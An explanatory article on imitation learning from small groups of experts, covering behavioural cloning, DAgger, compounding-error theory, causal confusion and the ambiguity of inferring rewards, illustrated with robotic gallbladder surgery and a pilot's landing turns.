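# Training AI on small elite populations and the problem of generalizing human skill

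## What it means to learn a skill from a few experts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to describe. A surgeon can close off a small duct in seconds but would struggle to write down the angles and forces involved. A pilot landing in a crosswind or a tennis player returning a serve would have the same difficulty. Few people have mastered such skills, so a system may learn from only ten people or even two.

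### The basic terms, in one example

Before removing a gallbladder, a surgeon must close the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood. The surgeon squeezes metal clips onto each tube and cuts between the clips. Surgeons in the United States perform more than 750,000 of these operations a year, according to *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded the clipping and cutting on gallbladders taken from pigs.

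In this set-up, the operator sits at a console, sees the tissue in three dimensions through a headset and moves the robot's instruments with two hand controllers. Thirty times a second, the system stores images from the surgical camera and from small cameras on the instruments, along with the position (three numbers) and orientation (four numbers) of each instrument's tip and how far its jaws are open. A demonstration is a recording of one performance of a task, including what the performer saw and did at each moment. The demonstrator is the person at the controls, expert or not. These demonstrations last about four seconds on average, so the average demonstration contains over a hundred observation-action pairs.

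A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does next. In symbols, π(a | o) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* on observing *o*. Behavioural cloning, the simplest imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action. Suppose that in one frame the open clip applier stands two millimetres to the left of the duct, and the demonstrator moved it one millimetre to the right. Training adjusts the network so that this movement becomes more probable when a similar picture comes up, and does the same for every other recorded moment. Formally, it minimizes

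−Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ),

summed over every moment *t* of every demonstration. Nothing in that sum records whether the clip held. As *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, points out, a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that the robot will meet.

A reward function measures success by giving a numerical score for how good each situation or action is for the task. For the clip, an engineer might award ten points for a fully closed duct, deduct a hundred for torn tissue and deduct a little for every second that passes. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to obtain a higher total reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes this approach, in which the human expert scores the machine's attempts, from imitation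 learning, in which the expert performs the task. Trial and error often takes thousands or millions of steps (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). No hospital will let a robot practise on patients by failing, so demonstrations are the obvious alternative.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations the reward function that the demonstrator was pursuing. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it and behavioural cloning as the two main approaches to imitation learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as asking "why" an expert acts and not only "how". When removing a gallbladder, surgeons commonly leave two clips on the part of the duct that stays in the patient and one on the gallbladder side, with room for the scissors between. A cloned policy reproduces the movements that produce this arrangement.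 An inferred reward function might capture its purpose, which is a double seal where a leak would do harm and a gap wide enough to cut. A robot could then pursue the same ends on a shorter duct where the copied spacing would not fit.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". A method that assumes every recorded movement was the best one available will treat an expert's habits and mistakes as part of the goal.

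### Performing a task and judging a performance

The same operations can also provide data for a skill assessment model, which rates how well a person performed but does not perform the task itself. Lavanchy, Zindel and colleagues (2021), in *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm*, built one for gallbladder removal. A neural network finds the instruments in the video, a second stage computes features of their motion over time, and a linear regression turns those features into a rating. The model distinguished good skill from poor with 87% accuracy. *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Mainwaring, Guidozzi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies of how to measure skill in this operation, lists it as a model that scores surgeons from 1 to 5 on applying clips.

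Training a model to perform a skill requires different data from training one to judge it. A policy needs data on the actions themselves, preferably from skilled people. A rating model can use video alone, but the video must include weak performers as well as strong ones, and someone must rate each of them. Mainwaring and colleagues warn that such a model may inherit the limitations of the human rating scales used to label its data. It may also learn features that merely accompany skill in the surgeons it was trained on. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a 2026 review, lists equipment, camera angle and preferred operative style among the possible examples.

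Success at rating surgical skill is therefore weak evidence of success at performing surgery, and vice versa. A model that ranks surgeons correctly may contain nothing that would help a robot place a clip, and a robot that places clips reliably does not provide a way to assess trainees. A skill rating can fail as a reward function because it was fitted to human surgeons, nearly all of whom are at least trying to clip the right tube. Smooth, economical motion may well separate the better surgeons from the worse, but a robot could be rewarded for moving that way to the wrong tube.

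### Why recordings of experts are scarce

Developers of language models began with a huge stock of existing text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned from about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) taken from the internet. Potter (2026) observes in *How to Train Your Robot* that robotics has no comparable public stock of data. The shortage is worse for elite skills, and researchers have documented it best in surgery.

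One cause is that few people have the skill. Surgeons need years of practice before they can operate safely, and there are already too few of them to meet hospitals' needs. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a projected shortage of 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons in the United States by 2036. Each hour surgeons spend recording at a console reduces the time they have to operate.

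Equipment also limits how much training data can be collected. Recording a person controlling a robot requires a robot and an operator, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings are usable for training. Surgical video is far more plentiful, but it lacks the instrument readings that behavioural cloning needs. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates those readings from the video. Its average error for surgical scissors was 9.5 millimetres, which is large when the target is a duct a few millimetres wide. Recording can go wrong even in a purpose-built laboratory. Hansen and colleagues report that an instrument camera was mounted upside down for one of their early specimens.

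Recording experts also requires permission. Nelson and colleagues list safety protocols, ethics review boards and patient privacy as obstacles to recording in hospitals, and Chen and colleagues add that robot manufacturers restrict access to the motion data their machines produce. Professional sports teams have a reason to keep recordings secret too, since rivals could study them. For over a decade, the main public benchmark for surgical manipulation was JIGSAWS, which contained about three hours of demonstrations. Nelson and colleagues assembled a collection of 780 hours from more than 50 institutions. However, 489 of its 499 hours of operations on human patients came from procedures with CMR Surgical's Versius robot, so public access to clinical data in the collection depends almost entirely on one manufacturer.

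A large total of hours or recordings can also come from very few people. ImitateCholec contains more than 18,000 demonstrations, all by two research assistants who are not clinicians. They could produce so many because they used clips with the latch disabled, which let them clip the same duct repeatedly. A network can learn one person's approach to a duct in fine detail from that much repetition, but it learns almost nothing about how much surgeons differ from one another, because the sample size for that question is the two people who gave the demonstrations.

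### Four ways of generalizing

A model generalizes when it does well on cases that were not in its training data. When that data comes from experts, a case can be new in any of four ways.

| What is new | Placing a clip | Other skills |
|---|---|---|
| The repetition | Another clip by a surgeon whose earlier clips are in the training data | Another landing by a recorded pilot |
| The person | A surgeon with no recordings in the training data | A pilot from a different airline |
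| The situation | An artery that crosses the duct | A crosswind, or a left-handed opponent |
| The task | Stitching a wound | Flying a helicopter after learning from aeroplane pilots |

The top two rows differ in how the model was tested. A leave-one-supertrial-out test holds back one repetition from every person, so each tested person also appears in training. A leave-one-user-out test holds back all the recordings of one person and tests the model on them. Results on the two tests can differ widely, because a model that has seen a surgeon before may recognize the surgeon's habits and reproduce the associated rating without having learned what good technique looks like in anyone else. Tests on outside data or at several centres are rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2025 review, counted 37 studies of skill assessment and training, of which three reported such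 tests.

A rating model has to handle new people whenever it is used. A policy that controls a clip-placing robot has to handle new tissue instead, and people matter mainly as the source of what it copies. Robotics researchers have therefore focused on new situations and tasks. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible changes into 22 kinds, including lighting, camera position, the wording of an instruction and the robot arm itself, but not a change of demonstrator. Its definitions assume a single "expert policy", and a change counts as behavioural if that expert would act differently as a result.

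Changes that look minor can still make a task hard for a trained policy. Nelson and colleagues tested suturing policies on a wound shape and lighting that were absent from the training data. A standard imitation policy trained only on about six hours of suturing averaged roughly 50% success on individual steps under familiar conditions and 5% under the new ones. A model first trained on some 600 hours of varied surgical recordings fell from about 73% to 54%. These figures are rough because each step had only ten or twenty trials, but the standard policy's drop is too large to attribute to chance.

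Success on new specimens also may not show that a robot can handle harder ones. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot to clip and cut, and it succeeded on all eight new pig gallbladders. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. The robot was trained on recordings by Hansen and colleagues, who had excluded roughly one specimen in ten for abnormal anatomy such as a crossing artery. At that rate, eight unselected gallbladders would include about one with abnormal anatomy. When Chen and colleagues tested a cutting task on abnormal gallbladders, adding real-tissue video to training on plastic models raised average success by 42 percentage points on normal gallbladders and by 23 on abnormal ones.

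Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier suturing benchmark in which large general-purpose robot models, already trained on many kinds of everyday manipulation, lost to a small policy trained from scratch on suturing. The everyday training did not make up for the missing surgical practice, but Nelson and colleagues' own results suggest that broad training within surgery does help with new tasks.

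### Three questions, and what could answer them

A learned skill may generalize further for some rows of the table than for others, so a claim that a system "generalizes" means little without specifying the row.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis define imitation learning as copying one or more proficient agents, "collectively referred to as the expert". Treating them as one expert simplifies the equations, but several surgeons may place a clip in different ways. Behavioural cloning minimizes a sum over recorded moments, so unless someone reweights the data, the surgeon who recorded the most has the most influence on what the model learns, whether or not they deserve it.

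Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, though they allow for exceptions. A striking exception is transcendence, in which a model trained only to imitate scores higher than all its demonstrators. A learner can also misread its experts, mistaking an accidental feature of the recordings for what the experts were trying to do.

Theorems can prove what follows from an assumption, such as that an expert always acts optimally, but they cannot establish that a given surgeon fits it. Controlled experiments provide the best evidence on whose behaviour a model adopts, because they can change the mix of demonstrators while holding everything else fixed. Most of them use games or simulated experts, where demonstrations cost little. Tests on unseen experts directly measure how well a model generalizes to new people, and audits of datasets show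 how many people the model could learn from. A working robot or a win against a champion proves that a result is possible under the conditions tested, but seldom shows what caused it, because such systems usually combine imitation with other methods. Studies of human experts can help show whether the recordings contain the information the expert relied on, which no test of a model can show. For example, a surgeon may judge by the feel of the tissue, which a camera does not record.

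## Theory of how copying fails outside the expert's own situations

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the situations an expert got into, and experts mostly avoid trouble. A racing driver who never touches the grass leaves no recording of how to get back onto the track. Once the policy is driving, its own actions determine what it observes next, so a small error can take it into a situation the recordings do not cover. A difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use is called distribution shift, and here the policy itself causes it.

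### Why small errors grow with the length of a task

Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step is scored from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's own situations, meaning the share of recorded moments at which it would choose a different action from the expert.

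Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would have done, so it meets the situations that the expert would have met. Its chance of making that first mistake at a given step is therefore no higher than its error rate at that step of the recordings. Added up over the whole task, those chances come to at most εT. After the mistake, the policy may face a situation that no recording covers. In the worst case it never finds its way back and pays the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost is then at most

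εT × T = εT².

With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, this bound is 100, equivalent to getting every step wrong. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the policy would get at most εT steps wrong on average, or 1. When each step carries an independent 1% risk of a mistake, the policy has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing without one. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, and about 114 of 200 if the task is twice as long.

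Reaching the full bound of 100 requires a more damaging pattern of errors. A policy that always gets the first step wrong, but agrees with the expert at the other 99 recorded moments, also has an error rate of 1%, yet it gets every step wrong if it cannot recover.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A policy first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task, and the expert states what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. Those answers are added to the training data, a new policy learns from all the data, and the cycle repeats.

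DAgger's bound is of order uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement can raise the total cost only if the two disagree, which happens with probability ε on average, and then by at most u. When mistakes are easy to repair, u is about 1, and the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. But when a mistake can't be undone, such as a surgeon cutting the wrong duct, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is no better than the one for behavioural cloning.

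The comparison of 1 with 100 also assumes the same ε in both cases. For DAgger, ε is the error rate on situations that half-trained policies end up in, which may be harder to get right than the expert's own.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. A human expert supplied the steering. Extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because its expert, a planning program, always jumped from further back and so never demonstrated what to do right next to one.

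DAgger needs an expert who stays available throughout training, and it requires letting a half-trained policy attempt the task. This is harmless in a racing game. On a real road, it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations the learner would reach, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine noted in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). One substitute, used in surgical robotics, is the recovery demonstration, in which the operator deliberately starts from a bad position.

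### When task length stops mattering

For more than a decade, the εT² bound was the standard theoretical argument against behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound is too pessimistic for a policy trained in the usual way, by minimizing −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ). The older argument adds up the error rates of the separate steps to estimate the chance of departing from the expert at some point in a run. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly by treating each whole run as one piece of data.

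Suppose that the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation. Let n be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies that the learner chooses among, and R the largest total reward that a run can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The task length T does not appear in this bound. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, then R = 1. With a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes a hundred steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a point, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as in the favourable case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this in general, even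 one that queries the expert. They ran experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward put on a fixed scale, and the learner's shortfall did not grow as runs got longer.

The result holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's own and the same network is used at every step, instead of a separate one for each. If the expert acts partly at random, the bound on the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With such an expert, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with T² when every step earns reward.

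Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when these conditions fail. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who slips at random and a learner that tries to match what the expert would achieve without slips. Once the slip rate exceeds roughly 1/T, learning from recordings alone can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with T. Intuitively, recordings without slips become rare as tasks get longer. At one slip per hundred steps, 37% of 100-step recordings are clean, but only about one 1,000-step recording in 23,000 is. Querying the same fallible expert about the learner's own situations reduces the requirement to order T². The model assumes a constant slip rate, whereas a surgeon presumably slips more at difficult moments. The experiments used arithmetic problems and language models instead of physical skills.

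The other condition fails when the learner's network is too limited to reproduce the expert's policy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proved that querying the expert then has a benefit unrelated to task length. A learner that can query the expert only needs to represent how much reward each action leads to if the expert takes over afterwards, which can be simpler than representing the expert's whole policy. Recordings alone do not make this possible. In simulated control tasks, the paper's method beat both behavioural cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

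### Continuous movement

A chess program can choose exactly the expert's move, but a robot that should move its clip applier 1.37 millimetres will always be off by some tiny amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learner can make its average distance from the expert's action as small as 1/n and still fail to match the action exactly at any moment. Counting mistakes, as Ross and Bagnell, and Foster and colleagues, do, is then useless, and the analysis has to measure how fast small deviations grow instead.

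Copying errors can grow exponentially, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks for which the error in use after T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error on the expert's recordings, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The proof uses two machines, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilize the other. The recordings do not contain enough information to tell the machines apart, so any simple policy that imitates well must destabilize one of them. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing or moving at random eventually produced less error than any of the learned policies.

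This lower bound applies to every method that uses only the expert's recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning, provided that the resulting policy responds smoothly to the current state alone and any randomness in it is the same in every state. If the machine is unstable, the bound applies to every kind of policy. But these are worst cases that the theorists constructed deliberately. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, and its performance did not worsen on longer runs.

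More recent work suggests that the danger extends beyond artificial examples. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured how action errors spread from individual states in trained systems. Where the results were clear, errors commonly grew, and clearly stable states were uncommon. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small cloning error can blow up in a model of plasma control, but also shows that a small enough error is safe in simple linear systems.

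One possible fix is to round continuous actions to a finite set of options, which makes exact matches possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach and how to control the rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can itself compound exponentially.

A more common fix is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that chunking raised the success rate from 20% to 89% on Libero-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. Chunking helps partly because people pause. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators stopped for several steps at the handle, perhaps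 to check their grip. A policy given only the current image has no information about how long it has already waited, so at each step it randomly either waits or moves.

Lazzati and colleagues found that a policy could get most of the benefit of chunking on Libero-10 by choosing each action from an observation several steps old, which gave 87% success. An older observation comes from a time when less error had built up, so it looks more like the expert's recordings. This worked less well on a task that involved hanging up a tool, where success was 28% for the ordinary policy, 52% with old observations and 75% with chunking. In their worst-case analysis, error over T steps can grow as 2ᵀ for an ordinary policy, and as (k + 1)^(T/k) for one that looks k steps back or acts in chunks of k. For 100 steps and k = 10, this reduces the growth from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰, which is still too large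 to guarantee anything useful. When each action specifies a position to move to, the growth is only of order T², even for an ordinary policy.

With chunking, the robot does not react to anything new until the chunk ends. The theoretical guarantee for chunking in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) also requires that disturbances fade by themselves in the meantime. The paper's alternative is to add noise to some of the expert's runs so that the recordings include corrections. This is easy with a simulated expert but hard to justify with a surgeon operating on a patient. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proposes a policy that halts partway through when conditions have changed too much. This limits the damage but leaves the task for someone else to finish.

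### A guarantee about one expert

All these bounds compare the learner with whoever made the recordings. In Foster and colleagues' formula, *n* counts demonstrations by one expert with one fixed policy. Another thousand recordings of the same surgeon tighten the bound relative to that surgeon, but not relative to a colleague who approaches the duct from the other side.

Pooling the two surgeons' recordings does not solve the problem. At best, the pool can be treated as a single expert who acts unpredictably. The slower √n rate then applies, and the guarantee is relative to the average of the two surgeons' results. Even this guarantee may fail, because a policy that uses only the current picture can switch from one surgeon's technique to the other's partway through an operation, which neither surgeon did.

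*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of methods for problems such as routing and scheduling, found that most studies build their dataset from a single expert, typically an optimal one. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) allows for several demonstrators of unknown skill, but assumes they share the same good and bad behaviours and differ only in how often they produce the good ones. This assumption excludes cases such as two equally skilled surgeons who use different techniques.

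### Copying the wrong cue

A cloned policy can also fail because it responds to the wrong part of its input. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that include the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. That rule fails when a pedestrian steps out, because the light stays off until someone brakes. A network trained without the dashboard in view has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian. This failure is called causal confusion because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

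De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave some of them the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks almost perfectly predicted the expert's actions in recordings that weren't used for training. When performing the tasks themselves, the networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

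Skilled movement is smooth, so an expert's previous action usually predicts the next one. If an expert changes action once every fifty frames, a policy that always repeats the last action is right 98% of the time. But it never starts or stops anything, and its few errors come when the expert changes action, which is when the right choice matters most. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and notes that it can arise whenever a policy receives a history of observations, since the history reveals what the expert just did. A related failure occurs in driving, where a policy given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

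De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving simulator. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). Yet it drove only 145 units, compared with 269 for the other policy, and needed 2.9 interventions compared with 1.3. It also had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4, but these counts varied too much for that difference to be convincing alone.

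Lazzati and colleagues also found that robot policies given a history usually perform very poorly, but they suggest a different reason, which is that a small dataset cannot cover the many possible values a history can take. That may be true of their robots, but it does not fit the driving results so well. A policy short of data should also have been worse at predicting unused recordings, and the driving policy given a history was better at it.

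Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the same failures to ordinary distribution shift. It also lists recent examples, such as general-purpose robot policies that associate actions with a camera angle and ignore the instruction they were given. According to the paper, each case has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work in another case. More data may not help either, because if part of the right answer is already in the input, copying it solves the training problem perfectly, however many demonstrations there are.

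### What the remedies cost

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test which features the expert really responds to. With *n* features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained a single network to act on any of these sets by hiding randomly chosen features during training. They then looked for the right set either by asking the expert about situations where the policies for different sets disagreed most, or by running those policies and comparing their total rewards.

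Letting candidate policies perform the task worked better than asking the expert. It took tens of attempts on the hill and hopping tasks, and it recovered most of the lost performance in the Atari games, where asking the expert did not work. Asking the expert did help on the two simpler tasks, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for the hill and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. However, the method requires cleanly separated features. When the researchers scrambled the features of the hill task, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Letting candidate policies perform the task also requires a reward score and a setting where they can be allowed to fail.

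Other remedies need less from the expert but apply more narrowly. An engineer can withhold the history from the policy, but this also removes any useful information in it, such as how long a pause has lasted. The copycat paper's method needs no new attempts at the task, but it applies only when the misleading cue is known to be the previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, identify misleading features by varying the state in which the task starts. They don't need to question the expert, but they demonstrated the method on only two simple control problems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrators looked to steer the policy towards the relevant part of the image, so it works only if somebody tracked their eyes during the demonstrations.

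### Experts who know more than the model can see

All those remedies assume that the real cause is somewhere in the recording. Suppose instead that a surgeon pulls on tissue and can feel whether it is about to tear. Half the time it feels firm and the surgeon keeps pulling, and half the time it feels fragile and the surgeon stops. If firm and fragile tissue look the same on camera, the best that behavioural cloning can do is to average over the hidden information *z*:

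π(a | o) = Σ P(z | o) π*(a | o, z), summed over the possible values of *z*.

The cloned policy keeps pulling half the time, whatever the tissue is like. More recordings only make the estimate of one half more precise. Asking the surgeon about the learner's own situations does not supply the missing information either, because the surgeon's answers still depend on a sensation the model does not receive.

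In the recordings, a cautious start indicates fragile tissue, so giving the policy the surgeon's earlier movements seems to help. But when the policy is in control, it chooses how to start, and a cautious or firm start carries no information about the tissue. A policy that happened to start firmly would continue as if the tissue were firm. Hidden information can therefore produce the same symptom as the copycat problem, even though the previous action was a sensible clue in the recordings.

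Sriraman and colleagues note that a robot may be unable to reproduce an expert's policy, for instance because human demonstrators have richer senses, which would break a condition of Foster and colleagues' guarantee. The Super Mario experiment had a similar gap, since the planning program had full access to the game's internal state and the learner had only features of the image. Even with DAgger, the learner covered about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,250 long, but Ross and colleagues did not test how much of the shortfall came from the missing information. The 2026 thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* addresses the hardest version of the problem, in which hidden factors influence the expert and the learner can neither query the expert nor try the task. None of these works measures how much elite human performers rely on information that a learner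 lacks.

An engineer can add the missing sensor, or have the expert work from only the images the robot receives. But a new force sensor can't add force data to existing recordings, and a surgeon working without touch may no longer perform like an expert.

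## Theory of what actions reveal about an expert's goal

An expert's reward function could guide a robot in situations where a cloned policy has no recordings to imitate. But different reward functions can lead to the same actions, so recordings alone rarely identify the expert's.

### All the rewards that fit

Suppose an observer knows what the expert does in every situation *s*, and how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the expert can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and then acting as usual. Each step of delay multiplies a future reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1. The expert's policy π is optimal if no departure from it would help:

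Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a), for every situation *s* and action *a*.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterized the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because under it every policy is optimal, whether a champion's or a beginner's. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the first methods chose the reward under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, but an expert's real goal need not be the one under which the expert's advantage is largest.

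Later researchers kept the whole set, which they call the feasible reward set. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, describe its members with a formula that amounts to

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a).

Here V(s) is the total reward the expert expects from situation *s* onwards, and E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the situations that might come next. The last term, ζ(s, a), is what the expert would lose by taking action *a*. It is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest.

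With ten situations and four actions in each, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. If the expert always takes the same action in a given situation, the formula also has 40 free values, ten for V and 30 for ζ. Even complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour therefore determines none of the rewards exactly and shows only that the 30 values of ζ are not negative.

### A pilot who always turns wide

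Suppose a pilot lands at the same airport every day and always makes a wide turn before the runway. A tight turn would save one point's worth of fuel, but it is rougher for passengers and passes close to a radio mast. Every recorded flight had passengers on board, and the mast was always there. Three rewards could explain the wide turn:

- **Comfort:** a tight turn with passengers on board costs 3 points.
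- **Obstacle:** a tight turn near the mast costs 100 points.
- **Habit:** making the usual wide turn earns 2 points.

On the recorded flights, the tight and wide turns score −3 and −1 for comfort, −100 and −1 for the obstacle, and 0 and +1 for habit. The wide turn wins each time, so all three rewards fit the record perfectly. They give different instructions elsewhere:

| Reward | Passengers and mast (recorded) | Passengers, no mast | Mast, no passengers | Neither |
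|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Wide | Wide | Tight | Tight |
| Obstacle | Wide | Tight | Wide | Tight |
| Habit | Wide | Wide | Wide | Wide |

Once the airport takes down the mast, a robot pursuing the obstacle reward turns tightly to save fuel, while a robot pursuing either of the other two rewards still turns wide. The more dangerous error occurs in the third situation, where a robot that mistook comfort for the whole goal would fly close to the mast whenever the plane was empty. Another thousand recordings of the daily flight would not reveal this mistake.

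### The maximum-entropy method

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among rewards that also allows for imperfect experts. It describes each path by counts of chosen features *f*, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those counts, θ·f. The method looks for a probability distribution over paths whose average counts match the expert's. Many distributions do, so it takes the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preference between paths. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives

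P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training raises the weight of any feature that the expert's paths contain more often than the model's do, lowers it in the opposite case, and stops when the counts match.

The formula makes a strong assumption about the expert. Paths with equal rewards must be equally likely, and a path worth one point less must be about 2.7 times rarer. The engineer can therefore use the frequency of the expert's slips to estimate differences in reward. If the pilot turned tightly on 5% of flights, the wide turn would have to be better by ln(95/5), or about 2.9 points. But passengers and the mast were present on every flight, so the method cannot divide those 2.9 points between comfort and safety. If the pilot never turned tightly, the best-fitting gap would be infinite unless the engineer added a penalty for large weights.

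The inferred reward depends on the assumed model of slips. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A rival model, which applies the exponential rule to one choice at a time, gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. If a driver used all three equally often, someone using the rival model would infer that the shared road led to something worth ln 2 (about 0.7) points more than the separate route.

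Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They trained it on about 1,850 trips and tested it on 7,403 others, giving it the start and end of each. On average, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the real route's distance, a modest improvement on 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route and 75.3% for an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method. The researchers divided the data by trip, not by driver, so the result shows how well the method predicts new trips more than how well it predicts new drivers. They also fitted a single reward function to all the drivers together.

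Predicting routes also does not require knowing the drivers' true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) had shown in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's true reward, without recovering that reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, two policies with the same average feature counts earn the same average total reward, whatever the weights. The ambiguity about the true reward is therefore harmless when the learner only has to copy the expert under unchanged conditions.

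### Changed conditions and wrong models of the expert

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much ambiguity about the expert's reward remains with unlimited data. If the expert makes exactly the kind of random slips the method assumes, the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. If the expert never slips, the learned reward still identifies the best policies but may rank the others wrongly. Both results hold only if the robot uses the reward in the same conditions in which it learned the reward.

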